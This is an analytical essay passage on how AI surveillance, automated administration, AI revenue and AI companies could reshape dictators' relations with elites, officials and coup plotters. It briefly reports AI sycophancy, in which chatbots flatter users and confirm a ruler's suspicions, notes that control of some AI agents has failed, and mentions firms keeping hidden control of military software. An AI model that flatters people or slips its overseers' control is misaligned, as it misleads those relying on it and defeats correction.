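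County J's inspectors said openly that opening too many cases would make the county look corrupt, while opening too few would make them look lazy. The head of inspection in the county with the fewest cases was likely to lose the post. County J therefore tried to rank between second and fifth in number of cases among the 13 counties in its region, and made sure to arrest a few senior people each year as examples. These figures would mislead a ruler or computer system that treated them as a measure of each county's corruption.

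The detention rooms had six cameras each, and the rules required inspectors to film every interrogation, but some inspectors admitted that they switched the cameras off when they wanted to insult suspects or threaten their families. An AI system that reviewed the recordings would miss this abuse.

Subordinates also tell rulers what they want to hear. AI systems have a similar fault, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate an answer higher when it agrees with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its models because the update had made the model too flattering.

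A ruler who asked such a system whether his defence minister was plotting might simply get evidence for what he already suspected. This would be hard to notice, because a busy minister's calls and meetings always include something that looks odd. The ruler could reduce the problem by having the system assess officials without telling it whom he suspects. His staff would also have to give him a system whose findings sometimes contradicted him, and they might prefer not to, for the same reasons they avoid contradicting him themselves.

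### Who gets to read the files

Surveillance can weaken elites even if it never catches a plotter. In *When Algorithms Replace Parties*, Martínez Pérez (2026) argues that insiders who know the ruler is watching talk less to each other and hide their real views, which makes it harder to bargain with him as a group. His conference paper compares each of 65 authoritarian regimes with itself over time, from 2000 to 2023. Where governments adopted AI surveillance, such as facial recognition or predictive policing, ruling coalitions shrank, ruling parties became more united and power became more personal.

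Martínez Pérez interprets this as a loss of bargaining power among elites. The result is the most direct evidence so far that AI surveillance changes the relationship between rulers and insiders, but the direction of causation is uncertain, because a ruler who was already concentrating power would have good reason to buy surveillance systems. The unity of the ruling party is also hard to judge from outside. If insiders hide their disagreements out of fear, as the argument assumes, the party will look united even when it is not.

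Surveillance that keeps insiders silent also harms the ruler. Officers who don't talk freely to each other find it harder to plan a coup, but also harder to defend the country, much as they do under older methods of keeping officers apart. Officials who keep quiet about a failing policy leave the ruler less well informed, so surveillance can recreate part of the dilemma it was meant to solve.

The effect on elites also depends on who holds the tools. Some researchers argue that digital surveillance makes coups less likely but worsens conflict between factions, because the tools are more powerful than older ones and more people have them. A minister may struggle to overthrow the ruler if the ruler's agents are reading his messages, but he can still use what he finds in his rivals' messages to ruin them.

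China's inspectors already work in this way to some extent. According to *Reinforcing the power of China’s Commission for Discipline Inspection*, party leaders in a struggle with another official may have inspectors investigate that official's subordinates and friends. In County J, courts convicted 59 government employees between 2014 and 2016. Of these, 37 had come to the inspectors' attention through an investigation higher up, though not all of those cases were political. Inspectors have pursued the followers of fallen leaders, most famously those of Bo Xilai and Zhou Yongkang. Zhou was in charge of China's domestic security until 2012.

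The party has tried to keep the inspectors under central control. Since 2016, the commission one level up has chosen the heads of each local commission, as local party committees used to do. This makes it harder for a local party boss to use inspectors against his enemies, but it gives more power to those at the top of the inspection system. Even in County J, inspectors still sought the local party secretary's cooperation before going after a senior official.

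Local officials can also misuse a system that the central government designed for another purpose. In 2022, during a banking scandal in Henan province, officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red, which stopped them from travelling to a protest. Officials with similar access to a loyalty-monitoring system could mark their rivals as security risks, and the ruler might see only the resulting score.

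A ruler could limit access to the surveillance system to himself and a few trusted people, and have it record every search. Fewer insiders could then use the system against each other, but those few could still add or delete names, much as a secret police chief could. If AI reviewed more of the surveillance data, the ruler would need fewer of these people, but he would also have fewer people to tell him that one of the others was lying.

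Rulers can also use disinformation against elites. Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, studied 81 authoritarian countries between 2000 and 2014 and found that rulers were more likely to stay in office where regimes used more online disinformation. They argue that disinformation helps a ruler justify purges and discourage other elites from organising against him. For example, a ruler may find it easier to arrest a popular general after accusing him online of treason.

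Their result concerns the survival of rulers, which is the relevant outcome for a threat from insiders. But a ruler who lasts longer may have deterred protesters rather than generals, so the result doesn't show that disinformation worked on elites. Rulers who are already secure may also find it easier to run disinformation campaigns. The data end in 2014, well before AI could cheaply produce convincing text, voices and video. Rulers and generals can now fabricate recordings of each other, such as one of a general plotting against the ruler or one of the ruler planning to purge the army.

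## The party and the civil service

A ruler who can read every official's messages still needs officials to collect taxes, issue permits and run the schools, and to convince people in thousands of towns that backing the regime is worth their while. Civil servants do most of the administrative work and party workers do most of the persuading, though in many dictatorships the same people do both.

### What a ruling party does

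Much of a party's hold over its members comes from the promise of a career. A young official will put up with years in a poor county if he expects a better post afterwards, so the ruler gets loyalty now in return for a reward later. In China the party's Organisation Department manages these careers. *Reshaping the State* (Tsai 2026) describes how the department sounds an alarm when local leaders propose unsuitable candidates. The ruler can also change the route to the top. The Communist Youth League was a fast track to high office under Hu Jintao, but under Xi Jinping it does only youth work. The fast track now favours selected graduates, technocrats and people with close personal ties to Xi.

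A party also gives rivals a way to settle disputes without calling in troops. The political scientist Barbara Geddes argued that the factions of a ruling party are better off staying together than splitting. Members of a faction that loses one dispute keep their jobs and can try again.

Local branches tell the centre things it might not otherwise hear, such as which village is angry about a land sale. They also hand out the regime's favours, or rents. A local boss can, for example, get somebody's nephew hired in return for support. But favours to potential challengers may make them strong enough to turn on the regime.

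Magaloni argues that regular multiparty elections can strengthen the ruling party against the dictator, even where the party nearly always wins. One likely reason is that politicians the dictator passes over can threaten to run for another party.

### Whether parties make regimes last

Dictatorships built around a party have lasted longest since 1946, averaging roughly 25 years, compared with 10 to 15 for personalist regimes, in which one person dominates, and under 10 for military regimes. Soldiers who seize power often lack a party's ties to society. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) point out that military leaders do not routinely represent the rich or the other groups that may ally with them.

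These averages describe regimes, so they may not reassure a ruler. Geddes, Wright and Frantz report in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War also changed the regime. The Soviet regime lasted 27 years after Khrushchev's removal. A party may last partly because it can replace its leader, and a ruler would hope to use AI to prevent the party from doing so.

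The gap also reflects how scholars sort the cases. Geddes and colleagues classify regimes by whose interests the leadership group represents and how far its members can limit the dictator's discretion. Mobutu Sese Seko's party in Zaire enrolled every citizen but could not restrain him, so scholars usually call his regime personalist. If scholars exclude parties that fail to restrain their leaders from the party-regime category, parties in general will look stronger than they are.

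Regimes that are already strong may also be the ones that manage to build parties. Al Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of a later book by the same three scholars, reports that dictators who take control of the security forces or build ruling parties tend to stay in power. But building a party takes years, and a dictator who falls in his second year doesn't have time to do it. The Chinese and Vietnamese communists fought wars before they governed all of their countries, so they already had armies and discipline.

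Mexico is better evidence that parties matter, because the violent changes of president stopped after politicians founded a ruling party in 1929. But the founders had recently won a civil war, which may also explain the stability. Meng's finding that weak leaders lasted longer if they built institutions that constrained them also suggests that parties matter. Parties probably prolong regimes, but by less than the averages suggest.

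### Able officials and loyal ones

Rulers want capable officials, but in Egorov and Sonin's model of a dictator and his vizier, or chief adviser, a capable subordinate is also better at judging when to change sides.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, half of the plots that an official hears about would succeed with his help, and the other half would fail anyway. Joining a successful plot is worth 10 to him, joining a failed one is worth −12, and staying loyal is worth 0. He considers joining a plot only if he thinks it will succeed.

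| How often he judges a plot correctly | What he expects from joining a plot he thinks will succeed | Chance that a plot removes the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | −1 | 0% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 90% | 7.8 | 45% |

An official who can only guess stays loyal because treason is too risky. An official needs to be right only about 55% of the time for treason to be worth the risk, so even modest ability can be dangerous. Egorov and Sonin conclude that weak and vulnerable rulers have the most reason to settle for mediocre subordinates.

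In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists called their work a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. Political scientists are still developing the idea. Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on a model in which the ruler's right-hand man can attempt a coup to replace him.

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, gives another reason for the trade-off between loyalty and competence. In his model, a subordinate does a job, such as carrying out economic policy, and also chooses how loyal to be, which affects the ruler's chance of survival. An able subordinate has better prospects if the ruler falls, so he has less reason to help keep the ruler in power.

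*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI officials will appeal to governments because they seem to offer competence without ambition. Unlike human officials, AI systems do not build their own power bases, take bribes or defy orders out of conviction, provided the government succeeds in controlling them, but control of some AI agents has already failed.

An automated ministry would also be more valuable to a usurper, because its software would work just as well for whoever seized control of it. A human minister may refuse to serve the new ruler, or flee and take years of knowledge with him.

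If AI only assists officials, it may undo the advantage of hiring mediocre ones. A loyal but dim minister with a good AI adviser would do his job better, but he could also judge better whether a plot would succeed, which would make him a greater risk to the ruler. The ruler could have the system report any question about coups, but a minister can learn a lot from questions that are part of his job, such as which regiments are near the capital and which have not been paid.

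However, Zakharov's reasoning suggests that an able economist might become more loyal to the current ruler if a machine could match his work, because he would have less to offer the next ruler. The current ruler would also need him less.

### Automating the work of officials

China again provides some of the most detailed evidence. Many of its cities have a "city brain", a platform that pools and analyses data from government departments. Tsai and two co-authors studied these systems between 2020 and 2022, mainly in Hangzhou, a prosperous city that created the first one in 2016. They used official documents and interviews with local officials and scholars. Their research predates the current generation of AI, and much of what they describe is ordinary database matching.

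The city brain must first collect information that Chinese departments have long kept from one another, so that an environmental bureau could fine a company while the market regulator rated it excellent. Since 2015 cities have set up big data bureaus to combine these records. Hangzhou's annual appraisals depend partly on how much data each of its 101 departments and localities has uploaded, and the mayor severely criticises the heads of those that send too little.

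People still gather some of the information. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, one Hangzhou district sent out more than 1,500 volunteers a day to look for vehicles and travellers from Hubei, the province where the outbreak began. AI could do more of this work by analysing camera footage, electricity meter readings and payment records, and by reading the reports that people write. Departments would then find it harder to withhold information, which is one way they bargain. At first, this would benefit the mayor rather than the national ruler, because departments need the city leaders' approval to download the pooled data.

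Computers have also begun to decide simple cases. Businesses in Hangzhou used to wait weeks or months for a subsidy while several offices checked their documents. In March 2020 the city launched a website where a computer checks whether an applicant qualifies and sends the money within minutes. By July the site listed 152 subsidy schemes, which had paid out 2.1 billion yuan.

Current AI could draft decisions in less clear-cut cases, such as disputes over permits or welfare. Officials could then no longer help a friend, show mercy, or delay a file until the applicant paid a bribe. Such bribes are part of many officials' reward for loyalty. A ruler who automated their decisions might have to pay them more, or accept that they had less reason to support him.

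Someone still has to write the rules that an automated system applies. Programmers in Hangzhou had trouble automating the social credit system, which rewards and punishes people for their conduct, because officials had not decided how to score people or what the punishments should be.

Enforcement can also happen without an official on the spot. During the pandemic, Hangzhou's transport card identified holders at high risk of infection, who could not board a bus. In Wenzhou, the authorities blacklisted 186 people for hiding their illness or travel history, or for refusing to cooperate with disease control. Blacklisted people could lose access to trains, loans and better private schools. A card reader does not make the exceptions that a bus conductor or ticket clerk might once have made for someone he knew.

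Some discretion moves to whoever controls the database. When officials in Henan turned bank customers' health codes red to stop them travelling, they did not have to persuade policemen to stop each one. Tsai reports that this backfired and set off mass protests.

Rules that require a person to review a computer's output may have little effect if users don't follow them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used in six countries, including China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera. It lists users' failure to follow human oversight procedures among the features that enable authoritarian practices. It finds such features under both democratic and autocratic governments, though in different combinations. The evidence has gaps because it comes from public sources and the systems are largely secretive.

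The last task is reporting to superiors. Chinese local governments have two hours to report a serious traffic accident to the province, which may give them time to decide how to present it. Hangzhou's City Brain system sends details to a city team immediately. The city also monitors companies' electricity use to check whether they have resumed production. Electricity use is harder to fake than a written report, although a factory could leave its machines running with nobody working.

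If AI sent such data straight to the capital, local officials would lose much of their ability to hide bad news, but they would still decide which problems to act on. In Hangzhou, better information did not change officials' incentives. Their careers depend heavily on keeping order, so the city set up special teams for disease control and policing but none devoted to people's livelihoods.

Information did not always reach the right people. When torrential rain hit Zhengzhou in July 2021, the city's high-tech monitoring and flood controls performed badly, and many people died or were injured. Tsai and colleagues blame poor communication between departments, a problem that smart-city technology was supposed to fix.

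### Whether AI surveillance replaces the party

A ruler who gets information from computers may have less need for a party to inform him and help him manage elites. Martínez Pérez tests this idea in *When Algorithms Replace Parties*, the April 2026 conference paper that found smaller coalitions and more personal power where governments adopted AI surveillance. He measures adoption with an index of AI and big-data surveillance, and party organisation, elite unity and personal rule with V-Party, a dataset on political parties.

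His regressions use regime and year fixed effects, so they compare each regime with itself over time and remove changes that affect every regime at once, such as a worldwide fall in camera prices. They cannot rule out that rulers who were already concentrating power bought more surveillance.

The results support only part of the title. Martínez Pérez finds that as surveillance spread, ruling parties' local networks became stronger and opposition parties held a smaller share of seats in parliament. He argues that rulers turn the local networks into tools for controlling territory. So AI surveillance appears to replace the party as a place where elites bargain with the ruler, while the party keeps or even expands its work in towns and villages. He also expects unity to increase less in older parties, which would fit the idea that long-established parties are harder to reshape.

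China offers some support for this. Mao attacked the bureaucracy through mass movements, whereas Xi has concentrated power by strengthening party institutions, and has expanded digital administration at the same time. In Tsai's account, these institutions regulate ordinary officials but do not limit the supreme leader. Xi still uses the party to carry out orders but has weakened its ability to constrain him.

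### Whether states need people in order to serve them

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that states lose a reason to serve human interests when people no longer run them. Elections push governments to serve those interests, but their need for people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials may matter even more. A state that needs skilled and willing people has reason to educate them and to avoid angering too many of them. Officials can also soften a harsh law when they apply it, and soldiers can refuse to shoot.

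If AI did this work, these pressures would weaken without anyone planning it. Each government would automate to keep up with its rivals, save money and get a more obedient administration. Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to dictatorships too. They say that investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

Many dictatorships have depended heavily on officials and still neglected or killed much of the population. Stalin's government employed a vast number of people while it took grain from starving peasants in the early 1930s. During Mao's Great Leap Forward, local officials used their discretion to exaggerate harvests and please their superiors, which made the famine worse because the state took grain on the basis of those figures. Tens of millions of people died. Education does not guarantee democracy either, since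 the Soviet Union had a well-educated population for decades before it allowed competitive elections.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that states which depended on people have done terrible things, but reply that people kept some influence even then, and that systems which fail to meet basic needs eventually collapse. Such a collapse can take a very long time, however. North Korea's ruling family survived a famine in the 1990s and is still in power.

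A more limited version of the argument fits these cases better. A ruler who depends on officials has to look after them, but they may not care about anyone else. Automation would therefore weaken officials first. The public would lose most where officials had been protecting it, for example by overlooking unpaid taxes or warning a family about an arrest. Where officials mainly demanded bribes, some people might prefer the automated system.

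The ruler might lose influence too. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the law is. A dictator who relied on AI this way would still give the orders, but he might not understand the choices well enough to recognize bad advice.

The party would still have to win people's consent after offices were automated. AI can write speeches and answer complaints, but people also support a regime because it gives them a job, some status or a chance of promotion. A ministry that needs only a tenth of its current staff has fewer posts to offer supporters.

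Even well-staffed parties are not always good at winning consent. Under China's "pairing-up" system, party officials build relationships with people outside the party. Tsai finds that this work now consists largely of holding the minimum number of meetings each month and recording them. A ruler with enough force might decide he could do without this kind of consent, but he would then depend more on whoever controlled that force.

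A dictator could also automate officials' work but keep them on the payroll. They would still have salaries and titles to lose, so they might go on supporting him. But they could no longer pressure him by refusing to work, and they would have little besides his word that their salaries would continue.

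## Business, revenue and the firms that build AI

A ruler who automates officials' work but keeps them on the payroll still has to pay their salaries. In most countries, much of that money comes from taxes on farmers, shopkeepers and factory owners, which gives them some power over him. Oil revenue has made some rulers much less dependent on taxpayers, and AI might do the same for others. But a ruler who relies on AI for revenue will have to deal with the companies that build it.

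### Why taxpayers have leverage

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manufacturer makes a profit of 100 a year at home and could make 70 abroad. The ruler can tax away at most 30, because the manufacturer would leave rather than pay more. If the ruler built a port that raised the profit at home to 120, he could take 50. He therefore has reason to provide ports, schools and reliable courts, and to listen when manufacturers complain.

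Nobody can move an oil well to another country, so if it produces oil worth 100 and costs 20 to run, the ruler can take as much as 80, whether or not his subjects trust the courts. Foreign aid also spares him from taxing people, although the donor can attach conditions or stop paying.

Political scientists call the result the rentier effect. A government with plenty of oil money can cut taxes, spend more on public services and buy off more of its potential challengers. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews the evidence, including a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. The villagers monitored public officials more closely when the experiment made them think of public money as taxes, but not when it presented the money as a windfall. Surveys in 15 African countries similarly found that people saw less tax enforcement and demanded less democracy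 where resource income rose.

### What oil does for rulers

Most studies find that oil helps dictatorships last. Ross reports that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became democratic between 1960 and 2008. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil reduced democracy.

Oil seems to protect individual rulers as well as regimes. Two studies that Ross cites found that authoritarian leaders with more oil stayed in office longer. One of them found the same for kimberlite diamonds, which usually come from large mines. It also found that alluvial diamonds, which people can dig out of riverbeds, could shorten a leader's time in office. Ross says nobody has carefully tested why these resources differ. One plausible reason is that a ruler's soldiers can guard a mine more easily than a river.

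Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute the main finding that natural resources keep countries authoritarian. They argue that earlier studies compared countries that differed in lasting ways unrelated to oil. When they compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, they found no evidence of this effect.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that this was true only until the 1970s. Before then, a few international companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms, and most of the seizures took place between 1973 and 1976. Countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate from 1940 to 1980, but after 1980 those without it did so more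 than twice as often.

The timing fits the idea that oil helps a dictatorship once the government controls the money. It isn't conclusive, because the Cold War ended in the same period and many oil-rich states are in the Middle East, where other regional history may have mattered. *Petro-friends* (Lee 2021) finds that foreign ownership of the oil sector improves leaders' chances of survival, possibly because a foreign owner brings a foreign protector. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rulers benefit only by taking oil from foreigners. Both findings could be right, since Andersen and Ross study democratisation and Lee studies leaders' survival.

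Scholars also disagree about which threats oil reduces. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, found that increases in oil income protected regimes from rival groups that would have set up a new dictatorship, but did not make democratisation less likely. They also report that dictatorships with growing oil income spent more on their armed forces, which may have deterred coups. Ross reads the evidence as showing that countries with high oil income over many years are less likely to become democratic, while short-term increases have no consistent effect. He suggests that rulers may need years to build up savings and ways of distributing the money.

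### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that income from AI would affect governments much as oil income does. They concentrate on revenue, but like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect governments to neglect people whose work they no longer need. If AI could do people's jobs more cheaply, governments would get their revenue from AI companies and the businesses that use their systems, and would have little financial reason to pay for schools or support the unemployed.

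Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives governments some reason to prepare their people for other work, and they need people to manage it. AI would keep improving and could eventually run the army and the administration too.

Drago and Laine's own examples show that resource income doesn't determine how a dictator treats his people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and one man had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still 109 per thousand in 2010. Drago and Laine cite research that traces such differences to credible threats of revolt, which push rulers to provide welfare. They doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from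 a government with advanced AI, which could detect most threats early and use drones against an uprising.

*The Intelligence Curse* also presents Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, as proof that good institutions can prevent the problem. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this. The commenter also doubted that AI would stop improving when it could do every job but was not yet dangerous, as the argument seems to assume.

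Drago and Laine suggest testing their argument by tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes. In 2022 that share was 11.5% in the average rich country, while Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75%. If the corporate tax share rose towards the Norwegian or Saudi figures in countries with large AI industries, their governments would be becoming less financially dependent on workers.

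### How AI income differs from oil income

Most dictators have no leading AI company to tax. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, lists global scalability among the features that distinguish AI from earlier automation. A company can serve customers worldwide from a few places, so the profits may go to a few countries. Rulers elsewhere who bought AI would save on wages but earn nothing from selling it.

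Even in a country with AI companies, the income from them depends on many other people. Data centres need electricity and chips, and most countries have to import the chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping data centres and key parts of the chip industry spread across democracies. The companies also need training data and customers who can pay. If automation left most people without wages, companies that sold to the public would lose their customers. Drago and Laine reply that businesses and governments could trade with each other, but a ruler whose AI companies depended on foreign buyers would still be vulnerable to a boycott.

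Revenue from AI reaches the companies before it reaches the ruler, as oil money did before the nationalisations of the 1970s. A ruler could seize an AI company, but it would probably be worth less to him than an oilfield. A nationalised oilfield can keep producing for decades if somebody maintains the wells. A seized AI system would keep running too, but better ones could overtake it within a year unless the people who knew how to improve it stayed. Those engineers can leave the country and may be able to take a copy of the system with them. The ruler's need for them would protect companies less if AI systems did most of the research themselves.

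Relying on a few AI companies for revenue could also give each of them more leverage than an ordinary taxpayer has, just as each person's refusal matters more when only a few people supervise an automated army. If five AI companies provided 60% of a government's revenue in equal shares, the government would lose 12% of its revenue when one stopped paying. The old business elites would lose influence, since a factory owner who stopped investing would no longer do much harm to the budget.

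### What China's police bought, and what it did

Governments can depend on AI companies for control as well as for money. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied this relationship in China's facial-recognition industry. They combined nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also collected software registrations from 7,837 companies. In one of the contracts, from 2018, police in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could recognise at least 30 million people.

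Local police in China bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both increases, so Beraja and colleagues also looked only at the unrest they could predict from local weather, especially on days when people were protesting elsewhere in the country. This gave a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The estimate depends partly on how the method randomly divides the data, and the median over 100 divisions was about 0.24.

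A year after buying the technology, police departments were also hiring fewer people, and a larger share of recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI reduces how many people a regime needs for control. But the staff who interpret the technology's output probably become harder to replace.

Facial recognition also seems to have reduced later unrest. Where the police had bought more of it, weather that usually favoured unrest had less effect. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras together cut it by at least half. Purchases of AI by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better local government. However, the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical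 significance in two of the four versions of the main test. The data on unrest also come from news reports, so the same pattern could appear if the technology frightened journalists out of reporting protests.

The companies benefited too. Within two years of winning its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these products were for shops and other private customers. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the contracts give companies money and access to government data, both of which they can use to develop several products. The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting, but only about 1% of those with such contracts exported anything, so that estimate rests on few cases.

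Beraja and colleagues' study suggests that police with AI could keep more protests small enough to manage without soldiers. The researchers do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, and their study provides no direct evidence on whether generals or party officials became more loyal.

### Needing the industry but not the company

In a 2021 draft, Beraja and colleagues called the relationship between autocrats and innovators a symbiosis, which requires that new technology improve the ruler's chances of staying in power and that his spending on it lead to more new technology. The published paper adds that a ruler who keeps needing better AI may find it easier to make a credible promise not to seize the companies that make it. He would lose future improvements if he broke that promise.

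A company's future work for the ruler protects it less from seizure if a competitor could replace it. Suppose the ruler could gain 100 by seizing a company whose future work is worth 20 a year to him. With a discount factor of 0.9, that work has a present value of 200, so he leaves the company alone. Now suppose a competitor could take over and do work worth 15 a year. Sparing the first company then gains him only an extra 5 a year, with a present value of 50, so he seizes it. He might still hold back if the competitor would respond to the seizure by investing less, for fear of being seized too.

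In the data, 1,095 facial-recognition companies had won at least one public security contract, so the police could probably have replaced most of them. A ruler can therefore depend heavily on an industry without depending on any particular company in it. He would depend more on each company if only two or three could build the systems he needed.

### New wealth and old elites

AI could also change which elites a ruler listens to. The political scientist José Kaire studies what happens when dictatorships open their economies to private business and foreign trade. In the interview *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) says that about half of all autocracies became more repressive after opening up, including Mexico, Malaysia and Senegal. Many economists had expected opening up to weaken dictators, because people who did not need the state for a job or a loan would be freer to oppose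 it.

Kaire argues that party officials and officers see new business owners as rivals who may force their way into power. If these established elites are strong, the ruler needs their support, so he reassures them by cracking down on outsiders. Mexico's presidents, for example, began repressing an opposition they had long tolerated because party elites feared the economic reforms. If the elites are weak, the ruler doesn't have to make this concession, and he can weaken them further by recruiting allies among the people who are getting rich.

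If the argument also applies to AI, an AI boom would be most dangerous for the opposition where generals and party bosses were strong. The ruler would want the new companies' money and technology, but he would have to reassure insiders who felt threatened by those companies, which he could do by repressing the opposition. Facial recognition would make this easier, because the same number of police could find and arrest more opponents.

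Kaire's evidence concerns trade and privatisation, which spread wealth to many people outside the state. AI may instead concentrate wealth in a few companies that the ruler can supervise. Established elites might then worry more about the ruler than about the entrepreneurs.

### Xi and China's AI companies

Kaire considers China the most relevant case. He says that Xi Jinping has centralised control of the AI sector and that one of Xi's closest allies heads the party's Central Science and Technology Commission. He also says that the state promotes companies that fit Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire suspects that the new technology elite could become an alternative base of support for Xi if it owed its success to him, but says that nobody yet knows how far this goes.

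The best-known case of discipline came before the current AI boom. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within two weeks the authorities stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a finance company he controlled. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. Beraja and colleagues write that he was detained for months, although the government never announced this. In February 2025 he sat in the front row at a meeting between Xi and business leaders, which the founder of the AI company DeepSeek also attended.

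The state also supervises companies that have not offended it. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The party's constitution requires a party organisation in any company with at least three party members.

All this shows that the party can inspect AI companies and punish their owners. It is much weaker evidence that the owners have become a political base for Xi. A government that only wanted to compete with the United States might also centralise control of AI and promote reliable companies. Kaire's interpretation would be more convincing if technology executives had gained a say in party appointments, or if Xi had relied on them in a dispute with the army or the party. Xi may not need their support, because he has already weakened the party's ability to constrain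 him.

Many of these companies also have patrons other than Xi. The main analysis in *AI-tocracy* leaves out contracts with the central and provincial governments, so the growth it measures came from sales to local authorities. A company that depends on a city's police chief may be more loyal to him than to a leader in Beijing. That could give Xi another reason to want central control.

### When a company becomes a servant, partner or rival

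An AI company is most likely to serve the ruler when he is its main customer and could easily replace it. It can ask for more money, but if it refuses an order, it loses the contract and a competitor does the work. Most of China's facial-recognition suppliers were probably close to this position.

A company the ruler can't replace is more of a partner. It may still need him for electricity, licences, government data or protection from foreign competitors, so both sides lose if they fall out. Foreign customers strengthen its position, because it could move abroad if the ruler took too much. He could take more if he stopped its engineers from travelling or paid a competitor to catch up, but skilled people might then avoid the industry, which would leave him with worse AI.

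A company can threaten the ruler only if it can help somebody else take power, for example by switching off the systems his police rely on or by keeping hidden control of software it built for the army. Wealth alone is not enough, as Jack Ma was one of the richest men in China and could not save his company's listing. The danger is greatest if one company runs most of the ruler's automated forces and its owners believe he is about to seize the company, because they would have the means to act against him and a reason to do it soon.

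A ruler could try to prevent this by dividing the work between two companies, much as other rulers set up a presidential guard to balance the army. If De Bruin's findings about rival military units apply to companies, the ruler would be in most danger soon after hiring the second company, while he still depended on the first.

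## How ruling coalitions come apart

An engineer, general or minister who could help bring down the ruler still has to decide whether to try, and his decision depends largely on what he expects other insiders to do. They may all want a new ruler yet stay loyal, because each expects to be alone if he acts against the current one. Game theorists call this a coordination problem.

Suppose two officers each command one of the capital's two garrisons, and overthrowing the ruler requires both. Each cell gives the first officer's payoff, then the second officer's.

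| | Second officer rebels | Second officer stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| First officer rebels | 6, 6 | −10, 2 |
| First officer stays loyal | 2, −10 | 2, 2 |

Two officers would both be better off if they rebelled together, but one who rebels alone goes to prison. With these invented numbers, each will rebel only if he thinks the other is more than 75% likely to join him. A coalition that has looked solid for years can therefore collapse in an afternoon, even if nobody has changed his opinion of the ruler.

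### Coups as contests over expectations

The political scientist Naunihal Singh built a theory of coups on this idea in *Seizing Power* (2014). He studied attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* reports that he also used hundreds of hours of interviews to examine seven attempts in Ghana. Singh argues that most officers want above all to avoid fighting each other, so they join whichever side they think is winning. As a result, the better-armed or more popular side does not necessarily win.

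Coup plotters rush to seize the radio or television station to announce that they have already won and that the whole army supports them. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) points out that such an announcement can come true even if it was false at first. The announcement works best when every officer hears it at the same moment, because each then knows that the others have heard it too.

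In 2019, the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó posted a video on Twitter at dawn calling on the army to abandon President Nicolás Maduro. The attempt failed. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh explains that a commander who saw the message could not tell how many other commanders had seen it. Officers also had reason not to follow Guaidó's account, since military intelligence might notice. Only low-ranking soldiers stood behind him in the video. Singh also told GZERO Media, in *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed*, that Maduro looked weak because he took 12 hours to appear on television.

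In Spain in 1981, by contrast, a small group of officers seized parliament and expected King Juan Carlos and the rest of the army to accept the coup. Geddes (1999) writes in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* that most officers would probably have gone along if the king had not immediately telephoned senior commanders to say that he would resist. Some obeyed him out of loyalty, while others concluded from his call that their colleagues would oppose the coup and wanted to be on the same side. Singh credits the king's television broadcast, in which he wore his uniform and medals. Private calls can evidently also work if each recipient can guess that the others are getting them too.

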